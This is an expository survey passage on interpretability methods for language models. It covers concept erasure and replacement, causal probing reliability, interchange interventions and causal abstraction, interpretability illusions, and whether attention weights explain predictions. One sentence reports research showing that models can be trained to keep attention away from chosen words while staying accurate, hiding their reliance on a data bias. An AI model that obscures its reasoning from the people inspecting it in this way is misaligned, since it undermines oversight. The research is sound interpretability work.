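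After erasure, singular and plural subjects have the same average hidden state, and no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the hidden state. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls this condition linear guardedness and notes that LEACE achieves it with the smallest average squared change of any affine edit (a linear map plus a constant). If the label of every example is known, a smaller edit is possible. When singular and plural are equally common, this edit shifts each hidden state by half the difference between the two averages, so both groups are centred on the midpoint.

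Linear guardedness doesn't guarantee that the property is gone. A non-linear probe may still recover it, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even a linear score can rank examples better than chance when the group averages are equal.

### Replacing its value

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) uses a method named AlterRep, which moves a hidden state to the other side of the probe's boundary. For a single probe with a direction $w$ of length one and its boundary at $w \cdot h = 0$, the edit that makes a subject singular is

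$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w - \alpha\,|w \cdot h|\,w.$$

The second term removes the component along $w$, and the third adds a new component on the singular side, whose size is set by $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ reflects a plural state across the hyperplane perpendicular to $w$. The full method does this for every direction that iterative nullspace projection finds.

Gradient-based edits do not assume that the property lies along straight directions. A researcher trains a probe with a hidden layer, freezes it, and then adjusts the hidden state until the probe predicts the new value:

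$$h' = \arg\min_{h'} \big[-\log p(\text{singular} \mid h')\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |h'_i - h_i| \le \epsilon.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps every entry close to its original value. These techniques come from research on adversarial attacks, which make small changes that cause a classifier to give a wrong answer. Such an edit may therefore change the probe's output without changing anything the model uses.

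The running example shows how removal and replacement differ. Suppose that in the last layer the subject's number lies along $w$, at $+2$ for plural and $-2$ for singular, and that the model computes

$$\log\frac{p(\text{are})}{p(\text{is})} = 1.5\,(w \cdot h) - 0.5,$$

where the constant is a slight preference for "is" due to the singular "cabinet". The numbers are invented.

| Input | Edit | $w \cdot h$ | Log ratio | Prediction |
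|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | None | 2 | 2.5 | are |
| | Remove number | 0 | −0.5 | is |
| | Replace with singular | −2 | −3.5 | is |
| The key to the cabinet | None | −2 | −3.5 | is |
| | Remove number | 0 | −0.5 | is |
| | Replace with plural | 2 | 2.5 | are |

After removal, the model predicts "is" for both inputs, so it still gets one of them right. Someone who tested only "The key to the cabinet" might conclude that the model does not use number. After replacement, the model gives a specific wrong answer for each input, which is much less likely to happen by accident. If $w$ had no weight in the formula, neither edit would change anything.

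Predicting where an edit should have no effect also helps. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* changes information in BERT about whether a word is inside a relative clause. If BERT uses this information to find the right subject, the edit should affect agreement errors in sentences with a relative clause and an attractor. The edit should make no difference when the subject and the other noun are both plural, or when there is no relative clause. The study also runs the edit with random directions for comparison.

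### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

An edit can leave part of the property in place or disturb other properties, and in both cases the model's output is hard to interpret. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems with validation probes, which are trained on different data from the probes that guide the edit and applied to the hidden state before and after it.

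Completeness measures how fully the edit changed the target property:

$$C_{\text{replace}} = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*), \qquad C_{\text{remove}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, P^*).$$

$\hat P$ is the validation probe's probability distribution over the property's $k$ values after the edit, and $P^*$ is the distribution a perfect edit would produce. Perfect replacement gives the new value a probability of 1, and perfect removal gives all values the same probability. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the validation probe still gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the edit, completeness is 0.1 if the aim was to make the subject singular, and 0.2 if the aim was to remove grammatical number.

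Intervention selectivity measures how little the edit disturbs another property:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\hat P_{\text{other}}, P_{\text{other}}),$$

where $P_{\text{other}}$ and $\hat P_{\text{other}}$ are the validation probe's distributions for that property before and after the edit, and $m$ is the largest distance possible. It has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores,

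$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S},$$

so an edit that scores zero on either one has a reliability of zero.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with Linzen and colleagues' collection of Wikipedia sentences. BERT had to fill in a missing verb, as in "the boy with the keys … the door", where it should prefer "locks" to "lock". The edits targeted the subject's grammatical number, and the other property was the number of the noun just before the verb. Canby and colleagues made the two independent in the training data for the validation probes, so that a probe could not use one noun's number to predict the other's. They left the correlation in the data for the editing probes, because researchers usually cannot remove it. In the last layer, the validation probes were 99.4 percent accurate for the subject and 88.4 percent for the other noun.

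The table shows each method at its most reliable setting in the last layer. The last three methods are gradient-based. RLACE, another removal method, searches for a small set of directions whose removal prevents linear probes from recovering the property.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
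| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Replacement, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replacement, non-linear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Replacement, non-linear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Replacement, non-linear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

More reliable edits generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. Without edits, BERT chose the right form 98.6 percent of the time. AlterRep made nearly all of these answers wrong under most settings. The gradient-based edits could cause as many errors, but only when Canby and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ beyond its most reliable value.

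AlterRep and iterative nullspace projection use the same classifiers here, so the classifiers cannot be the reason replacement worked so much better than removal. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal itself is the problem. Changing "boy" to "boys" gives another English sentence, and the edited hidden state should resemble the one BERT computes for that sentence. But no corresponding sentence has a subject without number, although a noun like "sheep" comes close. After removal, the validation probe therefore receives a hidden state unlike any it was trained on.

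This explanation also casts some doubt on the low completeness scores. A score of 0.33 means that after nullspace projection the validation probe still gave one of the two numbers an average probability of about 83 percent. The hidden state may have kept that information, or the probe may be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. Either way, removal is hard to interpret because BERT's later layers also receive the unfamiliar state.

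Gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. Grammatical number may therefore be encoded less linearly in the earlier layers, though Canby and colleagues do not claim that this refutes the linear representation hypothesis. They measured selectivity against only one other property, so an edit that turned "boy" into an unrelated noun would not lower the score as long as the grammatical number of "keys" stayed the same.

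### The best-encoding neurons need not be the ones in use

The gap between what can be decoded and what the model uses also appears in individual neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 neurons of multilingual BERT's hidden states by their importance for grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense. Two of their rankings came from probes, one linear and one that assumes a Gaussian distribution. The third, Probeless, ranks neurons by how much their average value differs between, for example, singular and plural words.

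They then tested whether BERT used the highest-ranked neurons. Setting neurons to zero hardly worked. They could zero about 400 in layer 2 without affecting the output, and when they zeroed 600 to 700, BERT mostly predicted meaningless punctuation. Shifting the neurons toward their average for the property's other value worked far better, just as replacement did better than removal in Canby and colleagues' experiment. Shifting 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 gave the same word with the other gender 37 percent of the time, while zeroing the same 50 never did.

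Of the three rankings, Probeless was usually the worst for predicting a property from a few neurons but usually the best for changing BERT's output. For grammatical number in Spanish, shifting Probeless's top 80 neurons in the last layer produced the intended change 40 percent of the time. The linear ranking reached 23 percent with 150 neurons, and the Gaussian ranking reached 16 percent with 140.

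Part of this advantage comes from how the edit works. It shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between the averages, and Probeless picks the neurons with the largest differences, so its edits are larger. The comparison between the two probe-based rankings is fairer. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate than the linear probe, especially with few neurons, but its ranking was usually less effective for changing the output. In a second model, XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless.

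### Swapping hidden states between sentences

In an interchange intervention, which needs no probe, a researcher runs the model on a source sentence, stores part of its internal state, and inserts it at the same place when running the model on a base sentence. The method is also called activation patching (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Because the model computes the inserted values for some input, unnatural states are less of a problem than with removal.

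Suppose we think the model finds the subject's number, then writes "are" if it is plural and "is" if it is singular. The base is "The keys to the cabinet" and the source is "The key to the cabinets". If the swapped part carries the subject's number, the model should switch from "are" to "is". If it carries the nearest noun's number instead, the swap changes that number from singular to plural, and the model should still write "are".

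Causal abstraction turns this into a general definition. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the network and $\mathcal{H}$ the simpler algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every permitted intervention $i$. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

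### Rhymes that a model encodes but does not use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) combined probing with interchange interventions to test whether models plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends in it. They gave models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and let them write the second.

They first trained linear probes to predict the second rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote that word. In the largest model of each family, these probes did much better than probes at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, the largest difference between the two at any layer grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Judged by probing alone, many of these models had planned the rhyme by the line break.

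Ma and Rui then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a line that called for a different rhyme, such as "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, the second line used the new rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. The swap had almost no effect in any other model. Even when they swapped this state at all layers at once, no other model used the new rhyme more than 7 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for Gemma-3-27B. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, swapping the state at the rhyme word itself worked well throughout, so these models kept using that word as they generated text.

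In Gemma-3-27B, swapping the rhyme word's hidden state stopped producing the new rhyme at around layer 30, just as swapping the line break's state began to produce it. Ma and Rui conclude that the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break, and they traced most of the transfer to five attention heads. Inserting a vector of zeros or a hidden state from an unrelated sentence at the rhyme word almost never produced the new rhyme, so disruption alone does not explain the effect.

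The swaps used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 63 percent runs from 48 to 78. A second method, which used more data, gave a consistent result. Among the three largest models, adding the average difference between two rhyme families to the hidden state at the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the state at the line break might influence the output only when someone replaces it. This is less likely because the state at the rhyme word loses its influence at the same time, and Gemma-3-27B must get the rhyme from somewhere.

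### Learned alignment maps

Swapping a whole hidden state transfers everything in it. To test a single property such as number, a researcher has to swap only the part that encodes it, and this part rarely coincides with a set of neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others developed, learns where the part is:

1. Choose an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that turns a hidden state into a new list of numbers of the same length. Reserve the first $k$ numbers for the property.
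2. Apply $\phi$ to the hidden states of a base and a source sentence.
3. Replace the first $k$ numbers of the base with those of the source, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to return to an ordinary hidden state.
4. Let the model finish, and compare its output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap.
5. Adjust $\phi$ to make the two agree more often, and repeat. The language model stays frozen.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on held-out data for which the model's output matches the algorithm's. In the original version, $\phi$ is a rotation. If it reserves one number, the edit reduces to

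$$h' = h_b + \big(u \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,u,$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source states and $u$ is a learned direction of length one.

A standard test case is hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues report that in a small trained network, no sets of neurons matched the steps of this algorithm, but sets of directions found by rotating the activation space did.

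### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that, for each possible output, every layer has some hidden state that leads to it.

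In the proof, a swap produces a new combination of numbers, which $\phi^{-1}$ must turn back into a hidden state. If $\phi$ can be any invertible function, one can choose it so that $\phi^{-1}$ sends each new combination to a hidden state that happens to give the desired output. The map then works like a huge lookup table, so a successful swap is no evidence of how the network computes its answer.

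Such a map might exist but be impossible to learn from data, so the experiments matter as much as the proof. Sutter and colleagues used flexible non-linear maps on the hierarchical equality task and reached over 80 percent interchange intervention accuracy on a small network with random weights, where chance is about 50 percent. They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Accuracy was close to 100 percent on the models with random weights. These networks were untrained, so the map must have supplied the solution, much as a powerful probe can learn a task from its labels.

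The maps worked on held-out sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the test names were absent from training. Accuracy also stayed near 50 percent for an algorithm that copies the first object in hierarchical equality, even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the map they used. A flexible map can therefore match many networks to an algorithm they do not follow, but testing on new kinds of input may reveal the mismatch. Random networks are as necessary a control here as they are for probes.

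### Should alignment maps be linear?

Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps blocks the proof. It also gave more sensible results in one experiment, where a Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task with names after about 3,000 training steps. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model's did, whereas a large non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate from the start.

Sutter and colleagues find the preference for linear maps intuitively appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even a linear map can contribute to the solution. A linear map will also miss a property that the model encodes along a curve. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet shown a pretrained large language model to encode such a property non-linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite several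 studies as strong evidence that some concepts are encoded that way. If they are right, researchers who allow only linear maps are making an assumption about how models encode concepts, which is one of the things interpretability research is trying to find out.

Geiger and colleagues accept that with unrestricted maps every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, but they deny that every such claim is an explanation. They propose a different criterion, that an explanation should predict what the model will do on inputs not used to find the explanation. For example, a model that has an algorithm for checking whether a price lies between two numbers should also handle prices in Turkish lira. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on such variants.

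Success on new inputs is a better reason to prefer linear maps than the linear representation hypothesis is, because researchers can test it case by case. It would equally support a non-linear map that also kept working. But no set of tests covers every new input, so the evidence for a map is always provisional.

### Illusions with linear maps

Even a rotation can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping part of a hidden state can change the output as expected through a pathway that is normally inactive. Suppose the direction $v$ encodes the subject's number, but no later layer reads it. Suppose also that a direction $t$, at right angles to $v$, would affect the verb, but has the same value for every normal input. A plural and a singular sentence then differ only along $v$, by some amount $\Delta$. If distributed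 alignment search picks the direction halfway between them, $u = (v + t)/\sqrt{2}$, the swap gives

$$h' = h_b + \frac{\Delta}{2}\,(v + t).$$

Swapping along $u$ moves the hidden state along $t$, so the verb may change. Swapping along $v$ or $t$ alone would have no effect, because the model does not use $v$ and the two sentences do not differ along $t$. The swap along $u$ creates a connection between $v$ and $t$ that the model does not use.

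*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2024 reply by Wu and colleagues, who argued that a direction is not an illusion just because later layers ignore part of it. A model might encode number along $u$ even though later layers read only the component along $t$, since nothing requires a representation to line up exactly with what later layers read.

The two sides are partly discussing different cases, which an experiment can distinguish. If the model really encodes number along $u$, then singular and plural sentences also differ along $t$, and swapping only the $t$ component will still change the verb. In an illusion, that swap will leave the verb unchanged. Makelov and colleagues do not reject swaps of this kind, but ask for additional evidence that the swapped part is faithful.

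*Parasite Features* shows that the problem can also arise when both directions are used and active in normal operation. The experiment tested a rule that neither English speakers nor Pythia-1B follow, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". But the model's hidden states encode gender and also have a direction that controls the number of the verb. A learned linear map connected the two, so swapping in the state of a feminine subject made plural verbs more likely.

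Rotations had a weaker effect in this experiment, and a small calculation shows why. A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so for the $v$ and $t$ above it can move the state along $t$ by at most $\Delta/2$. A general linear map can read along $v$ and write along $v + Kt$:

$$h' = h_b + \Delta\,(v + K t).$$

The factor $K$ can be as large as necessary. Under stricter conditions, *Parasite Features* proves that a rotation can produce such false features too.

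The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis than the rule about gender. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a language model might represent this carry. In Llama-3.1-8B, the experimenters found a linear map whose swaps changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, the model still solved 98.8 percent of addition problems, compared with 99.1 percent before. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relied on those dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may also represent the carry in a non-linear form that the map did not find.

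## Attention weights as explanations

An attention map is easier to obtain than a probe or an intervention, because the model already computes the weights. Since the weights are positive and sum to one, they look like percentages of importance. In the running example, a head at "cabinet" that puts most of its weight on "keys" may explain why the model writes "are", but this depends on what information the head takes from "keys" and how later layers use it.

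### What a weight leaves out

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the formula for an attention head's output as

$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, f(h_j), \qquad f(h_j) = W_O\, v_j.$$

Token $j$ contributes $a_{ij} f(h_j)$, but an attention map shows only $a_{ij}$. In an example with invented numbers, a head at "cabinet" divides its weight among three tokens, and $f(h_j)$ has two entries. The first raises the score of "are" relative to "is", and the second does not affect the verb.

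| Token | Weight | $f(h_j)$ | Weighted vector | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| keys | 0.15 | (4, 2) | (0.60, 0.30) | 0.67 |
| cabinet | 0.05 | (−4, 2) | (−0.20, 0.10) | 0.22 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | (0.48, 0.40) | 0.62 |

"The" gets 80 percent of the attention weight but contributes almost nothing, because its value vector is close to zero. "Keys" gets only 15 percent, yet it is the main reason the head favours "are". "Cabinet" also has a small positive weight, although it pushes the model toward "is".

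### Different weights, same prediction

Researchers first debated whether attention weights explain predictions in the context of text classifiers. In a typical classifier, a bidirectional LSTM produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then averages these states with weights $\alpha_t$, and a final layer predicts the class from $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

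For the first condition, they compared the attention ranking of the words with two other rankings. One used gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes as a word's input changes (with the attention weights held fixed). The other, leave-one-out, deleted each word and recorded the change in the prediction. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average $\tau$ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. When the task was to distinguish hockey posts from baseball posts, both averages were around 0.1. Having many irrelevant words could lower these figures, but it should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was generally much higher.

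For the second condition, they kept the hidden states of a trained model and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. They then searched, separately for each text, for adversarial weights $\tilde\alpha$ that differed as much as possible from the original ones:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\alpha)\big) \le \epsilon.$$

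JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. TVD measures the change in class probabilities, using the same distance as Canby and colleagues, and $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the model still gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Such adversarial weights existed for a large share of the texts. The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights changed positive predictions, probably because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis.

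Much of this comes from the LSTM. Its hidden state at "was" also contains information about "waste", so moving weight from one to the other may change little. In the extreme case where all hidden states equal the same vector $h$, $\sum_t \alpha_t h = h$ for any weights. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, add that training an LSTM to classify does not encourage each hidden state to stay close to its own word. Their remedies encourage this, for instance by also training the encoder to predict masked words.

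Jain and Wallace's second condition assumes that a good explanation rules out very different ones. They acknowledge that a prediction can have several sufficient explanations, and that the model's own attention layer might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

### Weights that a trained model can produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from adversarial weights. They objected that a model computes its weights with parameters shared across all texts, whereas Jain and Wallace chose the adversarial weights separately for each text. They also argued that attention scores can offer *an* explanation without being the only one, and they proposed four tests of whether attention can be used as an explanation.

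In the first experiment, they trained models with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On two news tasks, the F1 score, a measure of classification performance, hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934). On a diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. If a model does just as well with equal weights, it is no surprise that changing the weights doesn't change its predictions.

The second test measured how much attention weights vary when only the random seed changes. They varied a great deal for records without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those records less remarkable. But *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found such variation in other classifiers and concluded that interpreting models through attention may therefore be unreliable.

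In the third test, they trained a complete model $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending to different words:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b).$$

KL also measures the difference between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ determines how much that difference counts. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its weights had an average JSD of 0.615 from the original's. Trained models can therefore produce very different weights too, although Jain and Wallace's method exaggerated how easily this can happen.

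The fourth test gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial ones. Ordinary training therefore gives more weight to informative words. But this result is evidence about which words are useful for the task, and the LSTM could have relied on other words.

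*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the adversarial training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training failed to produce different weights. This is weak evidence that the original weights are unique, because a model trained to copy another model's mistakes is likely to learn the same patterns and therefore similar attention, as Tutek and Šnajder point out.

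Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on the kind of explanation wanted, plausible or faithful. "Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" disagree less about faithfulness than their titles suggest, since both advise against treating attention weights as the only true explanation of a prediction.

### Erasing highly weighted items

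Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank by importance the hidden states that the attention layer averages, regardless of what information from other words those states contain. They set a hidden state's weight to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

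In models that attend to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith then removed items until the class did change, either in order of attention weight or in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. For every model whose encoder mixes context into the hidden states, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. Without such an encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

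This approach equates importance with necessity for the decision. If three sentences of a question mention football, deleting one will not change the predicted topic from sports, even if the model used all three. Redundancy affects both rankings, so comparing them is more informative than the low number of changed decisions.

### Attention that people find convincing

One can also train attention to focus on the words people consider relevant. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) did this with an LSTM that predicts how one party in a sentence feels about or affects another. Annotators had marked the words that express the relation, such as "hurt" in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare". An extra loss term increased the model's attention to those words.

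To test faithfulness, they masked each word in turn to find the one with the most influence on the prediction. They then added up the attention weights of all words that had more weight than this one. This total is 0 if the most influential word has the most weight, and about 0.5 on average for a random ranking. On a corpus about who helps or harms whom, the extra training reduced the total from 0.78 to 0.10 for correct predictions, so the weights became much more faithful.

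On a second corpus, of opinions in news text, crowd workers preferred the trained attention in 34.7 percent of comparisons and the original attention in 18.0 percent, with the rest tied. Yet the total was 0.688, worse than random, so the trained attention was plausible but not faithful. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the longer annotations in this corpus included words the model did not need.

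Models can also be trained to produce misleading attention weights. Tutek and Šnajder describe work by Pruthi and others, who trained models to keep attention away from chosen words and found that they remained accurate. Such training could hide a model's reliance on a bias in its data.

### Weighting by vector length

The simplest fix for the problem in the three-token example is to use the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij} f(h_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight alone. Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT, whose heads put very large weights on punctuation and on the separator between passages. The separator's weighted vectors were short, which supports earlier researchers' guess that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. The separator's weight and the length of its transformed vector, $f(h_j)$, had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights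 tended to go with shorter transformed vectors.

BERT also reduces the contribution of common words in this way. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but attention weight was almost unrelated to word frequency (0.06).

In a German–English translation model, they matched each English word to the German word with the largest value and compared the matches with human annotations. In the best layer, using lengths instead of weights lowered the error rate from 29.8 to 25.0 percent, compared with 28.4 percent for a standard alignment program. Agreement with human annotators shows that the scores are sensible, but not that the model uses those matches to translate.

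### Following attention through the layers

Weights in a high layer refer to hidden states that already mix many words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to trace them back to the input. Let $\bar A_\ell$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $\ell$, averaged over heads. Attention rollout computes

$$\tilde A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2} \bar A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \tilde A_L\, \tilde A_{L-1} \cdots \tilde A_1.$$

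The identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each hidden state that passes through the layer unchanged, and $R_{ij}$ is the share of input token $j$ in the final state of token $i$. The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results. If "cabinet" has weight 0.5 on "to" in layer 2, and "to" has weight 0.4 on "keys" in layer 1, that path contributes 0.2.

Attention flow treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. The path from "keys" to "cabinet" can carry 0.4, the smaller of the two weights along it. A standard algorithm finds the largest total flow that the paths can carry together without exceeding any capacity.

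Abnar and Zuidema tested both on the agreement task from the running example. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural, and it was right 96 percent of the time. They then replaced each input token with an unknown-word marker and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the average rank correlation between this effect and each attention score.

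| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw weights work well in the first layer, where each hidden state still represents one word, and badly once each state mixes information from several words. But the success of rollout and flow did not carry over to a larger model. In a version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, the last-layer correlation with input gradients was 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for raw weights.

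Both methods leave out the value vectors and the MLP blocks, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "information flow" to mean only what the rollout matrix describes, not the exact evolution of the hidden states.

Decoder-only models, the type behind most current chatbots, pose a further difficulty because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If every token divides its attention equally among these, and $I$ is left out for simplicity, then after two layers rollout attributes 61 percent of the third token's state to the first token, 28 percent to the second and 11 percent to the third, even though attention was uniform in both layers. Abnar and Zuidema therefore advise correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before applying either method to such a model.

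### Does the score have the right sign?

Attention weights, vector lengths and rollout scores are never negative, so none of them can show that "cabinet" works against "are". Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this matters. They took the input feature $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removed it, and computed the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat y$:

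$$\Delta C = p(\hat y \mid x) - p(\hat y \mid x \text{ without } x^*).$$

If the score is positive, removing the feature should lower the confidence, so $\Delta C$ should be positive. An explanation violates the test when the score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. The table gives the share of violations for restaurant and business reviews, news topics and questions about images.

| Score | Reviews | News | Images |
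|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

This gradient measures how the prediction changes as the attention weight increases. In the three-token example it would be negative for "cabinet", so the score would have the right sign. Weighting by vector length did about as badly as raw attention. Liu and colleagues also found more violations in classifiers with more layers, for almost every method they tried.

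Weight times gradient succeeds partly because it is a linear estimate of the effect of setting the weight to zero, and the test measures something very similar. The same applies to Serrano and Smith's gradient ranking. If importance means the effect of removal, these scores are closer to the definition.

In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) multiplied each term of the attention sum by a learned score that depends on the word but not its context. This made attention weight times gradient a more faithful explanation. Averaged over several encoders, including BERT, removing the word it ranked highest changed 14.0 percent of decisions, compared with 11.7 percent in the unchanged models. For plain attention weights, which people usually plot, the figure fell from 8.4 to 7.3 percent.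 These results are for one of two common attention formulas. Plain weights also did slightly worse with the other.

### Attention sinks in current models

Current language models commonly give large attention weights to tokens with little content. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, identifies candidates by comparing the total attention a token receives with the average over all tokens. The survey counts a candidate as a sink only if it also contributes little meaning. A typical sink is the marker at the start of the text, which every later token can attend to.

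Because the weights must sum to one, a head can keep its output small by putting most of its weight on a sink. In the three-token example, "The" takes 80 percent of the weight and adds almost nothing, so the head's output vector is short. Hiding "The" from the map and rescaling the rest would give "keys" 0.75 and "cabinet" 0.25. The map would look more sensible, but it would no longer show that the head is adding very little.

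Sinks also complicate erasure tests. If we delete the term for "The" and leave the other weights alone, the head's output changes only from (0.48, 0.40) to (0.40, 0.40), so the sink looks irrelevant. If we also rescale the other weights, as Serrano and Smith did, the output becomes (2, 2), more than four times as long as the original, and the sink looks crucial. Both results are correct, because the first test measures only what the sink's vector adds to the output, which is little, and the second also measures how much the sink's weight reduces the other weights.

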